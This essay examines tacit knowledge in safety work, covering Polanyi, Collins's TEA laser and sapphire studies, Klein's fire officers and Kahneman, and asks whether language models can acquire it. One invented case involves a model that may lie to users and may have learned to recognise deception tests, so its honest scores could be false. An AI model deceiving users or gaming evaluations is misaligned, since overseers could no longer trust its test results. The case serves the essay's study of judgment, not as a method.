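# Can language models acquire the tacit operational knowledge that safety judgment relies on?

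## What is tacit knowledge, and where does safety work depend on it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides a person's actions or judgments but that they have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and sociologists have since used it to explain why some skills pass easily between people who work side by side but poorly through documents. It matters in safety judgments, which are decisions about whether a system, result or situation is safe enough to go on with, made before the evidence is conclusive. An operator starting up a chemical plant has procedures and instruments, but she also has a sense of which readings deserve attention, when to doubt a reassuring one and when to stop. Much of this may not appear in any manual.

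It is now a practical question whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can acquire tacit knowledge, because people would like to give them two kinds of work that depend on it. One is incident response, which means noticing, diagnosing, containing and ending a failure in a running system. The other is alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do.

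Two fields have studied tacit knowledge in people. Sociologists of expertise distinguish the ability to talk and judge like a practitioner from the ability to do the work. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study how experienced people decide in real settings with little time and poor information. In the field's best-known model, Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognises a type of situation and takes the first workable action that this brings to mind.

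### What "cannot tell" means

Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick out a face they know among a thousand others but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi (1962) had made the same point about skills in *Tacit Knowing*. He could ride a bicycle, but that did not mean he could tell anyone how he kept his balance.

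*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, asks whether "cannot tell" in the slogan means cannot tell at this moment or cannot ever tell. The bicycle example shows why the question matters, because Polanyi gave a formula for balancing. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The curve must therefore be wider at higher speeds and tighter when the tilt is greater. Nobody rides by working this out, though a robot with quick enough reactions might. So someone can state the knowledge, but stating it doesn't help the person on the bicycle.

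### Three reasons for leaving something unsaid

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Harry Collins, a sociologist of science who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from putting it into words.

Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or the person who knows it does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. For example, a nurse may know that one monitor on the ward reads high but never think to tell a new colleague, though she could explain it in a sentence.

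Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Typing is another, since skilled typists slow down when they return to the rules they learned by. Collins thinks science can in principle describe such abilities, even when the description is useless to the person who has them.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people learn it by taking part in the group's life. In an essay quoted on the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins argued that Polanyi had left out half of what cycling requires. Balancing takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic takes collective knowledge, because the rider has to know how people on that road treat one another. Language is also collective. No single speaker decides what counts as English, and what counts keeps changing.

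Collins's example of a master baker is closer to safety work. He argues that a machine can take over much of what the baker does, but that the judgment of how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal is collective. Deciding what is "safe enough" also means judging how far from the ideal is acceptable. A hospital, an airline and a video-streaming company will set different limits, and newcomers learn them mostly by watching what colleagues let pass.

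People who cite Collins against AI tend to drop two of his qualifications. First, he claims only that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow. His claim describes the present state of understanding and doesn't prove a limit on machines. Second, he holds that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person learning them. An expert who says "I just know" may therefore be relying on a plain fact that could be written in a manual, and neither the expert nor the pupil can tell by introspection. *The Relic Condition* (2026) examines this relational knowledge and argues that scholars unintentionally expose much of it in print, because in their papers they apply thresholds and rules of thumb that they never state as rules.

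### The laser that would not lase

Collins came to the subject through the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. Earlier gas lasers had worked only at low pressure, because in denser gas the electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadian design avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to.

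Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, telephone calls and the movement of staff. In a later book, he added that nobody succeeded in building a laser if their informant had not built one.

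One missing item was the length of a wire, as Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser draws its pulse from a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores charge, and a lead runs from the capacitor to the upper electrode. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected, but not how far apart they are. A builder working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. Every wire has some inductance, a tendency to oppose sudden changes in current, and a longer wire has more. This lead had too much inductance, so the laser did not work even though the builder had followed a correct diagram.

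People who had visited a working laboratory copied the awkward metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor up beside the electrode and so kept the lead short. Collins says that in the early days they did not necessarily know that the short lead was what mattered; they built in short leads "without knowing why".

The laser case is good evidence that experts leave out things they don't know they should include, but rather weak evidence that those things can't be put into words. Part of the trouble was rivalry. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth but not the whole truth. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. Once somebody understood about the lead, they could explain it in a single line of text.

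Copying a working laser did not guarantee success either. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy, could not make it run and gave up. A source laboratory gave others a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found this impossible, but another filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Part of the skill was knowing what a builder could safely ignore, which could not be learned from the equations.

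*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises the harder objection that it is unclear how this could be tacit *knowledge* when nobody knew that the lead had to be short. The builders got short leads by copying a layout, and none of them was responding to the length. This seems right about the individual builder, and it matters in practice because someone who has copied the frame without understanding it has no reason to keep the lead short when he next rearranges the bench. The same worry applies to a language model that has picked up an expert's habits from examples. The habits may work well in familiar settings without giving the model any warning of where they fail.

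### Knowing when to go on doubting

Anyone could see whether the laser in Collins's research worked, because its beam made concrete smoke, as he recalled in Times Higher Education's *My Eureka Moment*. There was no such test when he turned to physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, because they disagreed about whether a good detector should be picking up waves at all. They needed to know the right result to tell whether a detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find the right result. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Safety judgments often involve the same problem, since when an instrument detects nothing wrong, either the system is safe or the instrument can't detect the fault.

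A later study comes even closer to this kind of judgment. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed a Glasgow group that was trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A crystal's Q measures how slowly its ringing dies away after a knock. A Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got much above 50 million. Nearly every mistake in this experiment drains energy from the crystal and makes the reading too low. Energy can be lost through the thread that holds the crystal, the clamp that grips the thread, or the grease between thread and crystal.

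The Glasgow physicists used to run the experiment for a morning, get the same figure several times and feel tempted to accept it. Then one of the Russians came to work with them, and he would continue for days before he believed such a figure, changing the set-up by tiny amounts each time. The group's leader said patience was the main thing they learned from him. In June 1999 the figure they measured passed 100 million.

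Repeated agreement between readings had falsely reassured them. Any book could have told them to be careful, but Collins argues that no exact vocabulary exists for *how* careful, so they had to watch someone taking that much care. He still thought written reports could help. He proposed that scientists report how many attempts a result had taken, both at first and once they were practised, to give a reader at least a rough idea of how long to persist.

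### Talking and doing

Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about and judge a practice as its practitioners do. A person gains it through long immersion in their conversation, without doing the work. Collins and Evans hold in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that such a person's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. People who have it normally have interactional expertise too.

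A language model can seem like an extreme case of someone who can talk about a job but has never done it. How fair that comparison is depends on how developers build the model.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes training such networks as guessing under correction, in which the network produces an output, some form of supervision marks it as better or worse, and the weights change to make better guesses more likely.

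In the first stage, pretraining, the network is given a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the penalty is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. Nobody supplies rules, but any regularity that helps prediction can end up in the weights, including those no author stated, provided they left some trace in the text.

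In the second stage, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train another network to predict which answer the raters would prefer. Its predictions then serve as scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Raters can prefer an answer without being able to say why, so the model can pick up some of their unspoken judgment, along with their blind spots. Collins calls this human correction "retrospective socialisation" and contrasts it with the way a child absorbs language and morals together from a family.

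Developers then train the model on scored tasks, where a computer can easily check the result, as when a program must pass its tests or a proof must satisfy a proof checker. They let the model attempt each task many times and reinforce what succeeds. These verifiable tasks resemble building a TEA laser, where the test is whether the beam makes concrete smoke. This trial and error can take a model beyond what was in its training text, but it requires a trustworthy score, which the physicists arguing over gravitational waves did not have.

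Finally, developers run the model as an agent. Software carries out the commands the model writes, such as running a program, searching the web or querying a monitoring system, and returns the results as new input. This repeats until the task ends. Developers also train on these runs, so a model's training can include its own actions on computer systems and their consequences.

Current models train on images as well as text, and many also train on audio and video. Collins suggested in 2024 that models might one day handle speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire something like a child's early socialisation. They now do both to a high standard, though this does not mean they have been through anything like a childhood. The objection that a model has only read about the world is out of date in its simple form, but a narrower objection remains. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large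 Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that new scientific knowledge takes shape mostly in talk within closed groups of experts, and that models do not have access to that talk.

### Two invented cases

The following two cases are inventions, figures included. They give the argument something definite to work on.

At 2:10 a.m., a card payment company's service begins rejecting one request in five. The on-call engineer rolls back the previous evening's software release, and forty seconds later the error rate is back to normal. Under the runbook, the company's written procedure for such failures, she can close the incident after ten quiet minutes. When the ten minutes are up, she keeps it open because the recovery looks too quick. In this service's past failures, a backlog of repeated payment attempts took about fifteen minutes to clear, and errors fell gradually as it did. She wonders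 whether the failing requests are no longer reaching the error counter.

An alignment researcher is testing a model for deception, which his team defines as telling a user something that contradicts information in the model's own files. The model did this in 30 per cent of test scenarios before a new round of training and in 3 per cent afterwards, well under the threshold the team had set in advance. He doubts that the fall is real, because it is just as steep in kinds of scenario that the new training didn't cover, and the honest answers share oddly careful phrasing. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising the test.

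Either of them may be wrong. Small faults do clear quickly, and training does sometimes carry over to new situations.

| | The engineer's open incident | The researcher's doubted result |
|---|---|---|
| Already written down | The runbook and its ten-minute rule; the error graph; the log of releases | The scenarios; the definition of deception; both scores; the threshold |
| Could be written down | A backlog normally takes a quarter of an hour to clear; count incoming requests as well as errors | The answers share a phrase; the scenarios resemble the training examples; repeat the test on fresh ones |
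| May not be possible to write down | How quick is too quick in a failure nobody has met before; how long this company will put up with an open incident on a hunch | How odd a set of answers must look before it outweighs a good score; how many checks are enough; what the field will accept as deception in a borderline case |

The middle row is relational knowledge. Somebody could write it down in an afternoon, and a model given that note would be as well equipped on those points as the engineer or the researcher. The bottom row combines the group's sense of what is tolerable with the kind of patience that the Glasgow physicists learned by watching. Both people work through a screen and a keyboard, so they need little somatic knowledge, and a model's lack of a body matters little here.

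It is easier to find out who was right in the engineer's case than in the researcher's. By morning the engineer can compare the payments customers attempted with those that went through. The researcher can run more tests, but if the model has learned to recognise tests, another good score won't resolve his doubt.

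## How do experienced people recognise danger and decide?

The engineer in the invented payment outage kept her incident open because the recovery looked too quick. She could give a reason when she thought about it, but the unease may well have come first. Researchers in naturalistic decision making have spent about forty years studying where such unease comes from and how far to trust it. Much of their work goes back to a study of fire officers.

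### Twenty-six fire officers

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to study how fire officers choose what to do at a fire. They doubted that anyone in a burning building could follow the standard account of decision making, in which a person lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters and picks the highest total. They guessed that officers would compare just two options, which they thought was a radical idea, but found that officers usually didn't compare options at all.

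Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco presented their study in 1986 and gave the full account in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). They interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis, who had at least 12 years' experience and an average of 23. The officers described 32 incidents that had tested them, nearly all of them fires. The researchers divided each incident into decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have done something else, and counted 156. By the officers' estimates, they had made 78 per cent of these decisions in under a minute.

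The officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and known what to do at 127 of the 156 decision points. At another 11, he had met something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. He had weighed two or more options against each other at only 18, just under 12 per cent. Very occasionally a particular memory helped, as when one officer saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Mostly, hundreds of past fires had merged into a general sense of how such fires go. The officers often didn't feel they had made a decision.

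The 12 per cent figure is uncertain, partly because it rests on a loose definition of a decision point. A moment counted if at least two options existed. Officers usually couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. A stricter definition would have left fewer than 156 decision points, and officers would have compared options at a larger share of them. The researchers also had no formal check that two people would code an interview the same way, and they relied on officers' memories of their own thinking, which can mislead. In the study's favour, the interviewers looked for deliberation first and recorded recognition only when they found none. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model. The broad finding that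 these officers seldom compared options seems reasonably safe, but the study did not score how good their decisions were.

### From recognition to action

The recognition-primed decision model, which came out of these interviews, describes how someone can act well after considering a single option. An officer arrives and notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the age of the building. He has goals, perhaps to get people out or to keep the fire from spreading, and he knows something about how such fires behave. If all this matches a type of situation he knows, he has expectations about what will happen next and a short list of actions to consider in order, starting with the most typical.

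If the match is good, he takes the first action. If something about the scene bothers him, he runs a mental simulation, imagining the action being carried out and looking for any point where it could go wrong. He may then go ahead, adjust the plan, or drop it and try the next one.

One officer in the study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a sign. The usual tool was a harness that fastens from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He then imagined attaching the harness from behind and saw that it would strain her back. The next standard tool, a strap, had the same fault, and he couldn't think of a way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder,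 which buckles easily from behind. He pictured it working and called for one, all in less than a minute.

The woman then slipped out of the belt, which was sized for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat. Luckily, she fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, but ropes had gone out of fashion for rescues and he never thought of it. The case shows how fast the process can be and how it fails. People don't consider options that their experience doesn't bring to mind, and mental simulation catches only the problems they think to imagine.

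Expectations matter as much as the action, because they let an officer notice when he has misread the scene. When water reaches the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At a plastics factory it didn't, so the officer concluded that the fire was burning further in.

The leader of a crew inside a burning house sprayed flames at the back, but the water had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again. The room was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had responded to a mismatch between this fire and the ones he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together.

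The researchers looked for simple rules in the interviews but found none that a complete novice could safely follow. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a fine rule, but it takes expertise to know when a roof is about to collapse. Officers judge this partly by whether the roof feels spongy underfoot, but all roofs can feel spongy to a beginner.

The payment outage fits the model fairly well. The engineer notices a sudden jump in rejected payments and a software release the evening before, cues that together look like a familiar type of problem, a bad release. Her immediate goal is to get payments through, and finding the faulty line of code can wait. The typical action is to roll the release back. She doesn't compare this with restarting the servers or switching to a backup site, though she may stop to imagine whether the old version can read records that the new one has written.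 Once she is satisfied that it can, she acts. Because she has recognised the type, she also expects errors to fall gradually, and the forty-second recovery doesn't fit that expectation.

### Making sense of what does not fit

The model explains less about what people do after a mismatch like this. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) reports work that Klein's group did on this problem for the US Army. In their data/frame model, a frame is the story or explanation that a person uses to connect pieces of information. People fit data into a frame, but the frame also affects which data they notice and how they interpret them. A new nurse who sees a baby's temperature falling may conclude that the baby is cold, while a more experienced nurse who has also noticed mottled skin may conclude from the same reading that the baby is ill.

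The model has six activities, and the engineer could go through all of them in this one incident. Her first frame is that a bad release broke payments and the rollback fixed them. She would elaborate this frame by filling in details, such as which change caused the failure. The quick recovery makes her question it. She could preserve the frame by attributing the speed to light traffic at two in the morning and a backlog that may have been small. She could compare it with a rival frame, that failing requests no longer reach the error counter. If neither seemed right, she would have to seek another. Suppose she then finds that the number of requests being counted has dropped by a fifth, about the share that had been failing. She would reframe the incident and now see the flat error graph as a symptom of the fault.

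Keeping a frame despite an odd reading can be reasonable, because most odd readings have mundane explanations. An engineer who abandoned her theory at each one would struggle to close an incident. The model describes her choice between keeping and changing the frame, but it doesn't specify how much anomalous evidence should change her mind.

In an early test, researchers gave six expert and six novice military officers sets of 11 to 17 short reports drawn from real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. In one set, a neglected sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera, which spread when people moved to another camp. Both experts and novices looked for connections, even among reports the researchers had added as noise. Later experiments found a clearer difference between the two. Experts were much more likely to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit. They also tried to understand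 the situation before planning a response. The groups were small and came from one military specialism, so the result is suggestive at best.

Sieck and colleagues also concluded that even experts don't have a complete mental model of a complex system. They work with fragments, such as a local cause and its effect, a rule of thumb or a pattern of cues. The engineer's belief that a backlog takes fifteen minutes to clear is one such fragment, and it is useful even if she has only a rough idea of how the rest of the payment system works.

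### Getting people to say what they noticed

Klein's group turned their way of questioning fire officers into a general technique, the critical decision method. The interviewer asks for one real incident that tested the person and lets them tell it from start to finish. The two then go back over it to build a timeline. At each decision point, the interviewer asks what the person was trying to achieve, what information they had, how far they trusted it and what else they could have done. It often helps to ask what a novice would have got wrong. Interviewers avoid simply asking "why", because people tend to answer with a plausible theory about themselves. Asking what they saw and heard at a particular moment is more likely to bring back a memory.

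Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in a 1993 study of neonatal intensive care nurses. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount that when asked about specific babies, the nurses described many warning signs and combinations of signs, including some not yet in any nursing or medical text. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical training could have misled a newcomer.

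*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes a similar problem with necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Several small changes may each be an early sign of it, but most babies in intensive care show these changes at some point anyway. Experienced nurses track the changes over time and watch for several appearing together. New nurses got little help with this from the teaching literature.

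Much of what the nurses knew was therefore relational tacit knowledge, in Collins's sense, because they could put it into words once somebody asked the right questions. Crandall and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers. However, agreement among nurses is weaker evidence than a record of how often each sign preceded an infection. A trainee can also learn from a list of signs that mottled skin matters, but she still needs to see some babies before she knows what counts as mottled.

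The same interview would help the payment company. If an interviewer asked the engineer what she had expected to see at 2:12, she might mention the fifteen-minute backlog. If asked what a new colleague would have done, she might say he would have closed the incident. The company could add both points to the runbook the same day. She would probably find it harder to say how quick a recovery in another service would have to be to worry her.

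### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgment, was inclined to distrust expert intuition, which Klein was inclined to trust. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he understood each candidate and could predict how they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the forecasts were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He and Klein spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement, and in their 2009 article they reported that they mostly agreed.

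Both accept that intuition is recognition, meaning that a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. It can therefore be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must have stable regularities, so that cues reliably go with what happens next. The person must also have had enough chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a wider consensus that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions of this kind.

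The regularities don't have to guarantee success. Poker players lose some good bets, but skill still improves their results. Stock traders have fewer reliable patterns to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. In some environments, experience can even make a wrong belief seem correct. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

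Confidence is not one of the conditions because a person can't tell from the inside whether a hunch comes from skill or from a shortcut that happened to produce an answer. Skill also varies between tasks within the same job. An auditor may be good at judging whether customers will pay what they owe but much worse at spotting fraud, though both judgments feel like auditing.

Experts have a poor record outside favourable conditions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between simple statistical formulas and human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, and the formulas did better in almost every one. William Grove and colleagues later reviewed 136 comparisons. The formulas did better in 63, the human experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65.

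Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that added up the scores on the test's 11 scales, weighting each score as the clinician seemed to. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, while the clinician could reach different conclusions from the same profile. A machine that only imitates an expert can therefore be more accurate than the expert, so imitation alone is no objection to it.

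Klein's side can fairly reply that most of these tasks offered only weak cues. Kahneman and Klein know of no such study in which the experts overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. A formula also needs a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. But studies of admired experts have a weakness too, because researchers usually find the experts by asking colleagues who is good, and colleagues can share a mistake. I would trust a nurse's sense that a baby is ill far more than a psychologist's forecast of a patient's next ten years.

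### Why rare disasters are hard to learn from

Rare disasters meet both conditions badly. Most operators never see one, so they can't practise, and a disaster may arise from an unprecedented combination of faults. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the steel has unexpected damage. Their experience of other buildings would give them the wrong expectations about this one.

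Everyday feedback can also mislead people about danger. Suppose a shortcut leads to disaster once in a thousand times. Someone who takes it 200 times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never having a disaster. About four in five such people will therefore have long experience suggesting that the shortcut is safe.

Stopping also gives people poor feedback. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report by a group of companies and researchers who study software failures, notes that people readily criticise a costly precaution after it has worked, because they never see the disaster it prevented. A company that delays opening until it has checked a system it has doubts about loses money and may never learn whether the delay was necessary.

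The ability to notice that something is wrong is more reliable in rare events than other parts of expertise. The crew leader above the basement fire didn't recognise what he was facing, but he knew ordinary house fires well enough to see that this wasn't one. People can learn what is normal from common events and use that knowledge to notice when a rare one begins. This may be enough for firefighters to decide to get out, though it won't show them how to put the fire out.

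In one case from the fire officers' study, an oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station in midwinter, with flames more than 50 feet high and no water on the site. The chiefs of six small-town fire companies had never seen anything like it. With no familiar type of fire to recognise, they had to reason their way through slowly, as a group. They stumbled around for two days and spent the third planning. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. They eventually brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. Eight of the study's 18 comparisons between options came from this one fire.

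### Engineers in an outage

Software engineers get more practice than pumping-station chiefs because their systems fail often. Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, studied one failure at the online marketplace Etsy. On 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, the site stopped showing its personalised homepage and showed a generic list of popular items instead. Allspaw interviewed the engineers and reconstructed what they did from chat messages, alerts, and logs of the graphs they viewed and the changes they made.

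A later summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline. Reports arrived at 1:06 p.m., and eight engineers discussed five different hypotheses during the incident. At 1:32 they narrowed the errors down to requests about a single closed shop. Four minutes later they found that the homepage sidebar displayed a company blog article that linked to the shop. Every time someone loaded the homepage, the software requested the shop's data and got an error. It stored normal responses for reuse but not errors, so it repeated the full, slow request for each visitor. The engineers removed the article, and the sidebar was back soon after two o'clock.

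Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in the engineers' diagnosis. They first looked for a recent software change that coincided with the trouble. When they found none, they widened the search to anything that might have contributed. They then followed whichever idea came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent failure or an old one that had been hard to diagnose.

The engineers also relied on recognition, but they matched symptoms to particular past incidents, which the fire officers hardly ever did. Perhaps software changes too fast for engineers to group its failures into types. Kahneman's work gives a reason to worry about the third rule, because the failure that comes to mind first may only be the most recent or the most painful. The Etsy engineers guarded against this by checking each hypothesis they voiced against the data, but a single outage can't show how often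 that works.

The STELLA report adds three cases, from a 2017 workshop of about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. In all three, the engineers were surprised by how their own system worked. They began with quick, wide sweeps for cues, as the recognition-primed model predicts, but they did not find the answer quickly. They formed and dropped several hypotheses, and revised their picture of the system as they went.

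In one case, a service for building and testing software kept stalling, and the team suspected a component that passes messages between the service's parts. The monitoring console showed the component as healthy, and the outside company that hosted it said it was not the problem. But the engineers had seen errors in their own logs and odd behaviour in the queues, and they knew that the host had recently had trouble in the same data centre. They moved to a fresh copy of the component, and the service recovered. The payment engineer has to make a similar judgment, giving several untidy signs more weight than an official all-clear.

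SNAFUcatchers chose to study failures that people had handled successfully, and each company picked its own example, so the cases are unlikely to include teams that distrusted a console that showed no problems and turned out to be wrong. The cases are good evidence of how skilled engineers work, but they can't show how often such a hunch is right.

### The procedure and the work

Written procedures and actual work differ even where both are sensible. Fire officers are supposed to inspect the whole scene before acting, a step they call a size-up. One officer was walking round a burning factory when he saw flames coming through a wall. He stopped the inspection and aimed his hoses there at once, judging that it was a good place to attack and that finishing the inspection would take too long.

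At Etsy, engineers twice released changes without waiting for the automated tests to finish. They relied instead on colleagues to review the changes, which Allspaw counts as a fourth rule of thumb. They had judged that, for these changes that afternoon, it was better to have a colleague review the code than to wait for the tests. A newcomer who knew only the official process would see two violations, and one who copied the behaviour might conclude that tests are optional.

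Written guidance sometimes captures what experienced people do. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to resist the instinct to look for the root cause immediately. The Etsy team likewise put most of its early effort into limiting the damage. But the same guidance leaves assessing a problem's severity to "good engineering judgment", which engineers have to learn elsewhere.

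Procedures also depend on the system matching its description. In another STELLA case, engineers changed an installation script to set up one test server, and an automatic updater began installing a faulty program on several hundred servers. The site survived because the updater was broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version. Nobody had planned this, and repairing those machines beforehand would have made the outage worse.

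Engineers in an outage often have to give up one goal to protect another, for instance by switching off a feature to keep the rest of a site running. Maguire (2024) looked for such choices in an archive of more than 10,000 public incident reports. Searches for "tradeoff" and "sacrifice" returned 2 results each, while "disable" returned 101 and "revert" returned 70. Disabling a feature usually means sacrificing something, so the archive probably contains many such choices described in other words. The reports seem to leave out what the engineers thought they were giving up and why they thought it was worth it.

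## Can people judge a practice they have never performed?

People often have to judge risky work that they don't do themselves. At the payment company, a manager who has never been on call may decide whether the engineer can keep her incident open until morning. If he decides well, he has probably learned what such failures are like by talking to people who deal with them. Harry Collins and Robert Evans think that people can learn to judge a practice this way, and that organisations depend on it. Their argument grew out of debates about artificial intelligence in the mid-1990s, before they coined the term "interactional expertise".

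### Learning a practice from talk

Collins starts from an idea he took from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, that a group's understanding of the world comes from its language and its practices together. In Winch's example, what surgeons do in the operating theatre and the idea of a germ make sense only together. Likewise, the language of tennis could not have developed if nobody had played the game.

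An individual, however, can acquire the group's understanding from its language alone. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle, because it separates language from practice for the individual, though the group needs both. Collins illustrated it with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Lions would have no concept of a chair like ours, since their knees don't bend the right way for sitting on one. But Collins argued that a talking lion cub raised among people would learn what chairs are by talking with people who sit on them, even if it never sat on one itself.

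This understanding shows in conversation and in technical judgments, but not in performance. Talking about tennis doesn't teach anyone to serve, but someone who has talked to players for years might still judge well whether a player should change her serve.

The idea seems less strange given how specialists learn about each other's work. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, describes a field such as gravitational-wave physics as a group of people who each practise their own specialty and all talk to one another. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions may never analyse data, but she understands data analysis well enough from conversation to fit her work to it. She learns about specialties other than her own as an outsider with no specialty would, by talking to the people who practise them.

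Collins and Evans think that speaking a field's language is a skill that involves much tacit knowledge as well as words and grammar, and that people learn it by talking with practitioners. They also suggest that this skill would weaken or become distorted without continuing contact with people who do the work. This is plausible, though they say it still needs testing. For example, a manager who last talked to his engineers two years ago may know a lot about how their old system failed but little about the one that replaced it.

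### The strong interactional hypothesis

Collins and Evans's boldest claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become as fluent in a field's language as a contributory expert. Nobody could then tell the two apart "in any test involving language alone". For example, Collins argues that a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player by talking with tennis players for long enough.

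The hypothesis doesn't imply that many people reach this level, or that they could do the work. Collins and Evans call it a bold conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, a strong claim that invites attempts to refute it. Collins now suggests weakening it slightly, by limiting it to people who have been unable to take part in a practice since early in life rather than from birth, because some limitations from birth may affect how the brain develops.

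The claim is hard to test even in this form, because a person who fails may not have talked enough with practitioners, and one who passes may have learned something by watching or doing.

### Imitation games

The Cardiff researchers' main test is the imitation game, adapted from the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group sends typed questions of their own, typically six to eight, to two hidden people. One is another member of the group, who answers naturally, and the other is an outsider pretending to be a member. The judge then says who is who, how confident they are and why.

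Collins and Evans predicted that people would pass best as members of a group they had spent their lives listening to. Colour-blind people grow up hearing other people talk about colour, while most people with normal colour vision hear little about colour blindness. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note without a reference note, live mostly among people who can't.

Collins, Evans and two colleagues reported the first results in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006). Judges couldn't distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from full members, but they could pick out people who lacked that socialisation. Colour-blind players passed as people who see colour. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that colour-blind people had been immersed in the language of colour all their lives.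 Also as predicted, people with perfect pitch were better at hiding it than others were at faking it.

Collins and Evans doubted the strong hypothesis, so they then tested blind people to find where it failed. Blind players passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, while sighted players passed as blind 13 per cent of the time.

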